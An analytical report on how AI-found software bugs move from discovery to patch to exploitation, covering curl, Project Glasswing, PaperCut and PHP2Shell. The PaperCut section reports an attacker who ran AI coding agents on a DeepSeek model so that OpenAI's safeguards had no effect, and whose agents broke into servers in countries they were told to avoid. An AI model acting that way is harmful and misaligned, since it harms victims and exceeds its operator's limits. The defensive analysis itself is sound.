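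A stronger model can find bugs that weaker ones mostly miss. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, so those bugs may be easier to find now.

However, the models don't fall into a neat order. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes attempts to reproduce a bug that Mythos had found in the OpenBSD operating system. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. According to AISLE, GPT-OSS-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download, worked out the whole attack in a single run.

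The obvious response for defenders is to use several models and run each more than once. To search three projects, Echo spent $303 on Mythos, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 on GLM-5.3, or $355 in total. *Beyond Fable*, a comparison by the security firm SRLabs, also found that a second model added bugs even when it was much smaller than the first. The low overlap in Echo's test mainly protects attackers whose targets run software that nobody searches this thoroughly. Checking the findings costs far more than producing them, and each additional model adds more findings to check.

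### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Overlap can also give a rough idea of how many bugs both sides have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose a defender finds 60 bugs in a program, an attacker finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The attacker found 20 of the defender's 60, or a third. If the attacker also found a third of all the bugs in the program, there must be about 150. In general,

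N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each side found, and m is the number they share. The two sides have found 90 different bugs between them, so about 60 remain.

The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but the experiments above show that this is far from true. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, which each side has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each side has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each side finds 50 bugs, 40 easy and 10 hard. About 33 of these are found by both sides, and 32 of those are easy. The formula then estimates a total of 76 bugs, when there are really 150. Since the two sides have found about 67 different bugs between them, a defender who trusted the formula would expect about 9 undiscovered bugs instead of the actual 83.

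A large overlap can therefore give defenders false confidence. It may mean they have found nearly everything, or only that everyone has found the same easy bugs. HoF-Bench has a known total but a related limitation. An AI system had already found each of its 95 bugs, so the sample excludes bugs too hard for any current AI.

The estimate can also be too high when the two tools have different strengths, as a fuzzer and a language model do, because they find fewer bugs in common than chance would predict. False alarms also inflate it, because they lengthen each list without adding many matches. Applying the formula to Echo's unconfirmed findings would probably give too large a number for this reason, although differences in how hard the bugs are to find would lower it.

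### When many people search the same code

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, thinks that rediscovery is now routine. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls that maintainers used to owe security researchers a prompt reply and public credit in return for a rare insight, which the researchers kept confidential until a fix was ready. He argues that the insight is no longer rare, because language models are as good as almost any security researcher and maintainers can run them themselves. Attackers can run them too, so keeping a report confidential protects users much less than it did. He thinks the bottleneck is deciding which findings are real, and he suspects that attackers face the same bottleneck.

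Valsorda qualifies the claim that anyone can run such models, saying that freely available ones will take one to three months to catch up. He gives no count of duplicate reports. The best figure so far comes from XBOW. About a fifth of its 2025 bounty reports were duplicates, at a time when most researchers weren't yet using AI.

His argument and Echo's results can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because popular software gets searched many times. Echo's test put the chance that two other models had found a given bug at 30%. If five groups each ran a search with that chance of success, and their results were independent, at least one would find the bug 83% of the time. If each search had only a 1% chance, five searches would find the bug about 5% of the time, and even a hundred would miss it more than a third of the time.

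Real searches aren't fully independent, since groups that use similar models will tend to miss the same bugs. In the AISLE experiment, ten models each made four attempts to find each bug, and together they still missed 11. Extra searches with the same kind of tool mostly find the easy bugs again.

How long a bug stays secret depends as much on the number of searches as on the overlap between any two of them. Thousands of people have a reason to examine Chrome or curl, and some will report what they find. Perhaps nobody outside the vendor has ever examined the hypothetical accounting firm's file-sharing program. A bug that is fairly easy to find there could stay secret longer than a much subtler one in Chrome. Valsorda's argument is therefore strongest for well-known open-source projects like those he maintains, and much weaker for obscure products that an attacker has a particular reason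 to study.

More searching also means more attackers find each bug. This doesn't help defenders directly, because criminals rarely report bugs, but it makes each bug harder to keep secret. One careless group can expose a bug that a more patient group had hoped to keep.

### Two bugs that attackers lost

Defenders have publicly described at least two cases in which they found a bug that attackers already knew about and meant to use. One is the SQLite bug CVE-2025-6965, which Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found by July 2025. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, calls the bug critical and writes that attackers knew about it and were about to use it. Google reported it in time for the developers to fix it first. Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attack of this kind.

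However, Big Sleep found the bug after Google's threat analysts had learned that somebody was planning to use an SQLite bug, not in a routine search. Joyce explains that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack was coming. The search therefore began with a strong hint about where to look and a reason to keep looking. The case shows that AI can use a warning to find a specific bug quickly enough to matter. It is weak evidence that defenders would have found the same bug without the warning, which is what a rediscovery rate measures.

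In the second case, in May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed had been developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a wide scale, but Google thinks that its "proactive counter discovery" may have prevented this. If both are true, AI helped produce a working exploit, but it didn't last long enough for the attacker to use it widely.

Both attackers were preparing to use their bugs, and preparation can leave traces that threat analysts find. A spy who uses a bug rarely, against a few chosen targets, leaves fewer traces. None of the exploit writers RAND interviewed thought a customer's operation had ever exposed one of their bugs, although they seldom knew how their customers used them. Bugs that stay secret this way are missing from Google's announcements, because Google can report only the ones it has discovered.

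## From bug report to finished fix

When defenders find a bug that an attacker already knows about, the attacker can keep using it until someone fixes it. The second premise is that software makers fix the bugs defenders report. AI tools have made this less certain because they write reports much faster than people can check them.

### How curl handles a report

Billions of devices use curl, an open-source program and code library, to transfer data over the internet. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains how the project handles security reports. Each report goes privately to a security team of seven experienced maintainers, who reply within an hour on average. They question the reporter and try to reproduce the problem. This triage takes from a few hours to several days and usually involves more than one person. Most reports go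 no further, because they describe an ordinary bug or no problem at all.

If the report is valid, the team and the reporter agree on the bug's severity and write a first patch, which also shows whether they have understood the problem. The team then holds the fix for the next regular release unless the bug is serious.

A curl release in October 2026 fixed 24 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 16, 2026, it came six weeks after the previous one instead of the usual eight, and he also had to port 55 patches to three older versions. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team hurried because of one bug, only the third of high severity since 2021. Projects with a similar release schedule will often need extra releases to meet the 30-day and 45-day deadlines that Anthropic is introducing in January 2027.

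Writing the patch is seldom the slow part. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg notes that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the bug. The slides also quote an estimate from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of security engineers' time, before any repairs.

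Triage still needs people because a program can confirm that a bug exists much more easily than it can judge whether the bug matters. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes AI tools that combine curl's many options in ways no real application would, until something unexpected happens. The resulting bug may be reproducible and still endanger nobody, but recognising this takes knowledge of how people use the software.

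### Project Glasswing's open-source findings

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only this open-source work, because partners' repairs to their own products don't appear in the public figures.

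Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the work as of May 22. Anthropic (2026) has published newer totals on a public dashboard, which also covers findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | May 22, high or critical | May 22, all severities | November 2, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
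| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

In the high-or-critical column, the biggest drop comes before any maintainer is involved. By May 22, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed only 28% of these findings. They judged 91% of those to be real, and 62% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

The later rows of that column aren't strict subsets of the earlier ones, because the 530 reported bugs appear to include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at maintainers' request. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed bugs of similar severity, while maintainers had received 455 that they had not yet patched. Some of the reporting delay was because several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

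Anthropic says that a high or critical bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only bugs that already have a patch. In May, six out of seven reported bugs had none, so the figure left out the slowest repairs.

In May, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the low number of patches to most reports being well within its 90-day deadline. That explanation no longer holds, because all 1,596 bugs it had reported by May 22 had passed the deadline by late August. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for those bugs, about 60% of the bugs would still have been unpatched after five months. The true share could be somewhat lower, because some reports were duplicates and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers released without an announcement.

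Meanwhile, the number of reported bugs without a known patch rose from about 1,500 in May to nearly 4,500 in November, although many of the newer reports had not been reviewed by a human and may not describe real vulnerabilities.

### Why the patch counts disagree

Critics of Project Glasswing often cite a patch rate of under 1%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives both that figure and a rate of about 6% for May. Both rates count the same 97 patches, the first as a share of all 23,019 findings and the second as a share of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported.

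Only the higher figure measures how often maintainers fix the bugs reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the first stage as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Most of these had never reached a maintainer, and an unknown number weren't real vulnerabilities. Dividing patches by this total therefore counts unchecked findings as unfixed bugs. The rate would fall whenever Claude searched faster, even if maintainers fixed every reported bug on the day the report arrived.

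The unchecked findings still matter for users' safety, because a real bug in Anthropic's queue is as useful to an attacker as one that no defender has found. In November, about 28,000 findings had reached neither a security firm nor a maintainer. The high share of valid findings so far is a poor guide to the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

The number of patches is also disputed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been checking Anthropic's figures against the company's ledger, a public list of findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched bugs at the time.

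The gap has widened since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in the November ledger, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard's total rose by 208 to 629 over the same period.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, treats the 217 as a subset of the 629. The dashboard counts every reported bug for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The larger number is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a bug can receive a CVE entry before its patch is ready. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported bugs had no known patch.

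The ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. VulnCheck also cites these duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic delays, but the definition doesn't support this. Garrity's September audit is better evidence of rediscovery. It found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

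Garrity's most useful result is that Claude rated bugs as more severe than maintainers did. Among ledger entries that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. About four in ten of these bugs therefore seemed less serious to the people who knew the software. Overrated bugs take up time that maintainers could spend on more dangerous ones. Claude gave high or critical ratings to only 27% of all its findings in May, but the ledger contains a larger share of them because Anthropic reports the most serious-looking bugs first.

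Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it weird that almost none of the bugs had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The definitions clear up some of the confusion, but they don't explain why so many of the bugs reported by May still had no patch in November.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source projects have. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic knew of 97 patches from roughly the first three months of its open-source scanning. It attributes the difference largely to companies being able to order their own staff to fix their code, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and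 a negotiated disclosure.

The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than they are. Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities those customers found and left open, or how severe the 2,100 were. And customers who pay for a scanner have already decided to act on its results.

Large software makers also released unusually big batches of fixes in 2026. Stenberg's slides list a near-record 167 from Microsoft in the spring, at least 450 from Oracle, and 127 for Chrome, up from 30. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing for some time. These totals show that well-staffed companies can handle many more reports than they used to, but it's unclear whether they are keeping up, because none of the totals comes with a count of known bugs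 that remain unfixed.

Nearly every commercial product includes open-source components that the company selling it doesn't control. When one of them has a vulnerability, even a company with hundreds of security engineers may have to wait for a few volunteers to fix it, or write the patch itself and persuade them to accept it.

### The load on maintainers

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. Many of the AI-written ones were what maintainers call slop, long and confident reports of bugs that didn't exist. One example in Stenberg's slides cited a non-existent function and described a crash that never happened. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports to give people less reason to send slop.

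Reports soon became better and more frequent. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the quality was higher than ever. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to his weekly email of October 24.

daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. The team therefore has to work through six or seven reports for each real vulnerability. Better reports can make this harder, because a maintainer can dismiss an obvious invention quickly but may need a day to find the flaw in a detailed and mostly correct argument. Duplicates add to the work, since several people often run the same tools on the same code.

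Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with its model's findings. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports, without human review, to open-source projects that ask for them. *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. curl's maintainers decided to join because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity bug in curl.

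On November 5 the curl team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team judged that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

The 11% confirmed rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are valid, because Anthropic also counts real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem. Most of those problems weren't dangerous enough for curl to call them vulnerabilities, and the project had recently raised its threshold. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, so they provide little evidence of how well it recognises serious bugs.

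Reports from AISLE, the company behind HoF-Bench, have been much more useful to curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. AISLE also relies on AI tools, but its staff back up the findings and have contributed dozens of changes to curl's code. KIberblick describes a similar result from its own, much smaller project, which checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the bugs in 80% of its 120 reports. Careful checking limits how many bugs a finder can report, but maintainers seem to fix a much larger share of the bugs that pass.

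The curl team became too overloaded to handle every bug report in private. Since October 26, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity bugs in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them but attackers can also see them. Reports of high and critical bugs stay private. Stenberg acknowledges that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor bugs, and accepts this because of the team's workload.

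The change seems to be helping. By his email of November 21, reports had fallen to eight in a week, none of them a vulnerability, and newcomers were picking up public bug reports and sending in fixes. More than 200 people had contributed code in 2026, a record for the project. One quiet week doesn't show that reports will stay low, and less famous projects may struggle to attract as many volunteers.

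Some projects may soon have nobody to read bug reports. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg thinks a new team is unlikely to appear by then. If he is right, a bug that an attacker finds in the library after that could stay open indefinitely, even if a defender finds it the same day.

### Patches written by AI

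AI can write fixes as well as bug reports, which should shorten the queue of unfixed bugs. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The agent saved the work of writing patches, but researchers still reviewed each one before sending it. Claude Security also requires a person to approve each fix, according to SecurityWeek.

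Many of the 45 reports that curl received came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found some of the patches almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. One report was completely wrong, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open.

Curl's experience is too small a sample to give an error rate. The clearest measurements still come from the AI Cyber Challenge, where reviewers rejected more than a third of the basic agents' patches that had passed every automatic test. A maintainer who accepts a flawed patch may have to deal with its mistakes for years.

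A flood of patches can overwhelm reviewers, just as a flood of reports can. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer for the core of the Linux operating system, cut back his duties in November 2026 because poor AI-written patches were taking too much time. Stoakes estimated that they made up half of the submissions, if not more. Curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once. Stenberg suspects that some people who submit AI-written changes don't understand them, which leaves the maintainer as the first person to think the change through.

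Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers with security. The credits pay for the use of its models, which could sort reports, merge duplicates and draft patches. They don't pay for the time of experienced maintainers, who are the only people who can safely decide to accept a change.

Even an expert's patch may fix only part of the problem. Whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers immediately give them to AI models and look for omissions or similar mistakes nearby. Stenberg hopes public discussion will catch more of these problems before a release. Attackers can search any project's fixes the same way, and an incomplete patch shows them where to start.

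## From finished fix to protected machines

Even a perfect patch protects only the machines that have it, and on all others the bug is now an n-day. The third premise is that users install fixes before an attacker reaches their machines. Attackers have become faster at exploiting published bugs, though they still ignore the great majority of them.

### What a patch gives away

A security patch changes the code at or near the mistake. If a programmer adds a check on the length of a file name, a reader can guess that long file names used to cause trouble. In open-source software the change is public, often before the release that contains it. With other software, anyone who has both versions can compare them.

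Turning that comparison into an exploit used to take skill and patience. An update may contain thousands of changes, most of them unrelated to security. The attacker had to pick out the ones that mattered, work out how to trigger the old bug, and build an exploit that worked reliably on other people's machines. A language model can read all the changes in minutes and then test repeatedly on an unpatched copy. This is also much easier than looking for a new bug, because the patch shows that a bug exists and roughly where it is.

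Google's figures fit this explanation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited bugs in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Zero-days, which Google defines as bugs that attackers exploited before a patch was public, rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, n-days rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven.

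Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to study patches, announcements and demonstration exploits. But the number of newly published bugs also doubled between January and August, which gave attackers more to choose from, and the figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever in the end, but only after a critical window of risk while companies repair existing software. Part of that risk comes from the repairs themselves, since every published fix is also a clue for attackers.

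### How soon attackers use a published bug

The median time between a bug's CVE publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) takes these figures from VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited bugs, which gained nearly 500 entries in those six months.

Attackers exploited half of the bugs in less than 80 days, and about 200, or roughly two fifths, within 31 days. For 23% of the bugs, the evidence of exploitation dated from publication day or earlier, so even prompt users had little or no time to patch.

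The number of bugs exploited within 31 days has held steady, and the share exploited by publication day is down from 29% in 2025. The fall in the median therefore seems to come mainly from bugs that attackers used to leave alone for several months. VulnCheck's Garrity notes that early exploitation hasn't grown as fast as the number of published bugs.

Attackers move much faster when a bug gives them access to a valuable product. In early 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a bug in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which companies use to control computers from a distance. According to Markovic's summary, Google saw one group of attackers exploit the bug within four days of its publication and five more within a week. They stole data and installed hidden programs. Hacktron was working for defenders, but its discovery also helped attackers reach customers who hadn't installed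 the fix.

Publishing a working exploit can matter more than announcing the bug. Field notes from rfxn describe a 2026 bug in cPanel, a program for managing websites. Somebody quietly probed servers for 17 days before cPanel's maker disclosed the bug. Attacks surged later, in the 72 hours after someone published an exploit that anybody could copy.

### Patching speed and exploit speed

As with rediscovery, suppose that the rate of patching is constant. The share of machines still open t days after a patch's release is then

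S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the number of days it takes for half of the machines to get the patch. If h is 30, an exploit that appears on day 30 finds 50% of the machines open. One that appears on day 4 finds 91%.

| Exploit appears on | Half patched in 30 days | Half patched in 7 days | Half patched in 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 98% open | 91% open | 50% open |
| Day 4 | 91% | 67% | 6% |
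| Day 30 | 50% | 5% | under 1% |
| Day 80 | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

At the 30-day rate, 6% of machines are still unpatched when an exploit arrives on day 120, compared with 16% on day 80. The change in VulnCheck's median would therefore more than double the number of targets, even if users patched as quickly as before. For 90% of machines to be patched by day 4, half would have to install the fix within about 29 hours.

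The constant rate understates how long the slowest users stay vulnerable. Suppose 80% of machines update themselves, with half of those patched in three days, and the other 20% never update. After a month nearly all of the first group is patched, but the other 20% are still vulnerable and will be a year later. A criminal who scans the whole internet can make a living by attacking those machines.

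An organisation also needs to patch nearly all of its machines, because a single unpatched one may be enough to let an intruder in. If a company has 20 servers and each independently has a 5% chance of lacking the patch, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 64%.

### Which machines get the fix

Browsers have the shortest delays because they download updates themselves. Phones do the same, though fixes from chip makers take longer to reach them.

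Companies often test a patch before installing it on a server, in case it breaks other programs they need. They also have to know that they run the affected software. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent the day of an urgent October release working out whether they ran PHP (a programming language for websites), where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked.

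Network devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways are more exposed because they sit between an organisation and the internet. Restarting one to install a patch can cut off everyone who connects through it. VulnCheck counted 68 exploited bugs in network devices over the half-year it covered, more than in operating systems (44) but fewer than in programs that manage website content (163).

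These devices attract spies as well as criminals. According to Security Affairs' *Google GTIG*, Chinese-linked espionage groups often target network equipment to keep long-term access. GreyNoise, which watches attacks through decoy machines across the internet, notes that most such devices can't run the security programs that would spot an intruder on an ordinary computer. A late patch on a firewall is therefore more likely to lead to durable access than a late patch on a laptop.

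Industrial equipment takes even longer to patch. A water plant can't stop its pumps whenever a patch comes out, so the update may wait for planned maintenance, and the supplier may have to approve it first. Many operators keep such equipment off the internet for this reason, which makes a bug harder for attackers to reach but doesn't fix it.

Some products will never get the fix. The October PHP bugs affected versions as old as 5.4, which came out in 2012, but the project issues official patches only for version 8.2 and later. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Some Linux distributors write their own fixes for old releases, but the owner of any other old server has to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting parts of the website. Until then, each fix for the new versions may reveal to attackers a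 hole that will stay unpatched in the old ones.

### The PaperCut campaign

Universities, companies and governments use PaperCut to manage their printers. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that PaperCut's maker released an emergency advisory and patches on August 27, 2026, when attackers were already exploiting two bugs in the program. A university's security team had given the company the information it needed to reproduce the problem.

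Another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the bugs the following Monday. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* gives a detailed account, because the company had been tracking the attacker's server since July. The attacker first built a practice network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and used AI to develop and test exploits against it. Meanwhile, the attacker got a list of real PaperCut servers from an internet scanning service.

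The attacker started with an empty workspace and was running code on a victim's server less than four hours later. Within two more hours, they controlled a victim's whole Windows network. Hundreds of AI agents then carried out the main campaign, breaking into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised servers at 395 named organisations in 48 countries, and nearly half of those servers were in education.

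The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's program for operating coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so any safeguards in OpenAI's own models had no effect. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Brazil and South Africa, but they broke into servers in both.

The attacker got less far inside the victims' networks, taking control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. The number 12 understates the danger, because the attacker left many of the other victims alone after the first break-in. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes, and at an American high school it took seven minutes from the break-in.

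Speed matters more here than skill. The bugs were already public and the attacker mostly used existing tools, but a user who planned to install the patch at the end of the week was too late. Once the attacker had an exploit and a list of targets, when they attacked any particular server was a matter of chance.

Trying again also takes an attacker very little effort. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examines files from an exposed server that an operator had used to attack PaperCut, possibly in the same campaign. The files show that the operator used AI to help analyse failures, change the code and attack again. A PaperCut server that escaped the first wave only because the exploit was unreliable might have been compromised in the next.

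Not every AI-run campaign works this well. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who set up an agent to choose targets, find exploits and launch attacks on its own. The agent had seven known vulnerabilities to work with, but the confirmed damage came from vulnerabilities the attacker exploited by hand.

### The PHP bugs of October 2026

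The two bugs known as PHP2Shell were a much larger test, because about 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP. The bugs had been in the code for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif exploited them with the help of AI. Developers elsewhere have presumably left bugs unfixed for the same reason, and better tools could make some of those exploitable too.

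Calif reported the bugs privately, and large hosting companies received fixes before the public release on October 21. According to Amazon's account in Poireault (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, someone using an anonymising service tried to exploit the bugs on the company's decoy servers on October 17. On October 20, the day before the release, a forum user leaked some of the details, and several more attempts followed in the early hours of the 21st.

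Amazon couldn't tell how the first attacker had learned of the bugs, or whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. Whittaker suggests that the attacker either stole the details or found the bugs independently. Sharing fixes early might have caused the leak in the first case, but in the second it was even more useful, because it protected the biggest hosts from an attacker who already knew about the bugs.

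The announcement set off a surge in exploitation attempts. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the following day. Security companies reported large-scale exploitation, but they were mostly counting attempts.

Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* that few of these attempts could have succeeded. Dozens of experts told Greig on October 23 that they knew of no successful attack. Most of the published exploits worked only under laboratory conditions, because real servers place data at unpredictable positions in memory. But Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck said his team had already found a way around this protection. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, warned that attackers were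 scanning for vulnerable servers and probably had lists of targets ready for when a better exploit appeared.

On October 22, a day after the release, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones, which suggests that just over 2% were safe. The true share was probably higher, because Linux distributors often fix an old version without changing its number, and an outside scan may miss this.

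GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records two successful exploitations of the company's own decoys among more than 209,000 attempts. The first came on October 28, six and a half days after the bugs were published and two days after the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. If half of all servers were patched within 30 days, 86% would still have been vulnerable when that exploit worked.

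On the same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that Chinese-linked hackers had used the bugs to compromise 24 firewalls. The attacks reached targets in four countries and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. If the report is right, skilled attackers with chosen targets succeeded while mass attacks were still failing. Whittaker wrote two days later that the expected wave of mass break-ins hadn't come, though many servers were still vulnerable.

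PHP users therefore had about a week longer to patch than PaperCut users, mainly because the bug was hard to exploit and some hosting providers patched early. Ordinary server owners patched no faster than usual. An extra week helps a company that is ready to patch, but it doesn't help a server running an unsupported version.

### Most published bugs go unused

PaperCut and PHP are unusual. By July 2026, VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 bugs found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same as its rate for all bugs. Those 14 included only one of the 126 Project Glasswing bugs with a CVE entry. Garrity concludes that, for now, AI models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find bugs first.

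Google found an even lower rate, with attackers exploiting 0.23% of the bugs published in 2026. The two rates differ largely because VulnCheck's catalogue is broader, with nearly 500 exploited bugs in six months compared with Google's 141 in eight months. Both rates are underestimates because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have yet to exploit some recent bugs. The median delay is 80 days, so many bugs published in the summer could still be added to the count.

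VulnCheck's comparison between AI-found bugs and others is also imprecise. It includes only 14 exploited AI-found bugs, so the true exploitation rate for AI-found bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. It's safe to say that AI discovery hasn't led to mass exploitation, but there are too few cases to conclude that attackers have no preference between AI-found bugs and others.

Google's data gives some reason to expect a preference. Half of the bugs that AI had probably found allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found bugs as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so AI tools did not find a larger share of the most dangerous bugs.

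Google's researchers attribute the difference largely to where people point the tools. Research teams use AI agents to examine infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. Google's sample is also incomplete, because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting one. The figures therefore cover the bugs that defenders choose to look for and publish, which may differ from those an attacker's AI would find.

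A low exploited share can also hide a growing problem, because a company's risk depends more on how often criminals exploit bugs than on how many bugs are published. When the number of published bugs doubles, the share falls unless exploitation doubles too. Attacks on bugs that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many a month.

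These figures mean that defenders don't have to install every patch at emergency speed. They can first fix the bugs that attackers are known to use, which is the purpose of lists such as CISA's. But a bug joins the list only after somebody has used it in an attack. The PHP bug joined five days after publication, and PaperCut's victims had only four days in all. If strangers can reach a program over the internet, a company has to judge how dangerous a bug in it is before there is evidence of attacks.

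### What faster patching costs

A patch written in a hurry may not work. PaperCut's first emergency fix failed within days, as Batista (2026) reported on August 31 in *PaperCut libera segundo patch após correção inicial falhar*. Researchers had found a way around it, so the company had to issue a second. It later replaced its emergency patches with ordinary maintenance updates, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026). A careful customer had to update the same server three times in a few weeks, and one who stopped after the first patch may have wrongly believed the server was safe.

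Waiting safely for a patch can also disrupt service. After the PHP leak, French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches, accepting a small outage for visitors to prevent attackers from causing a larger one.

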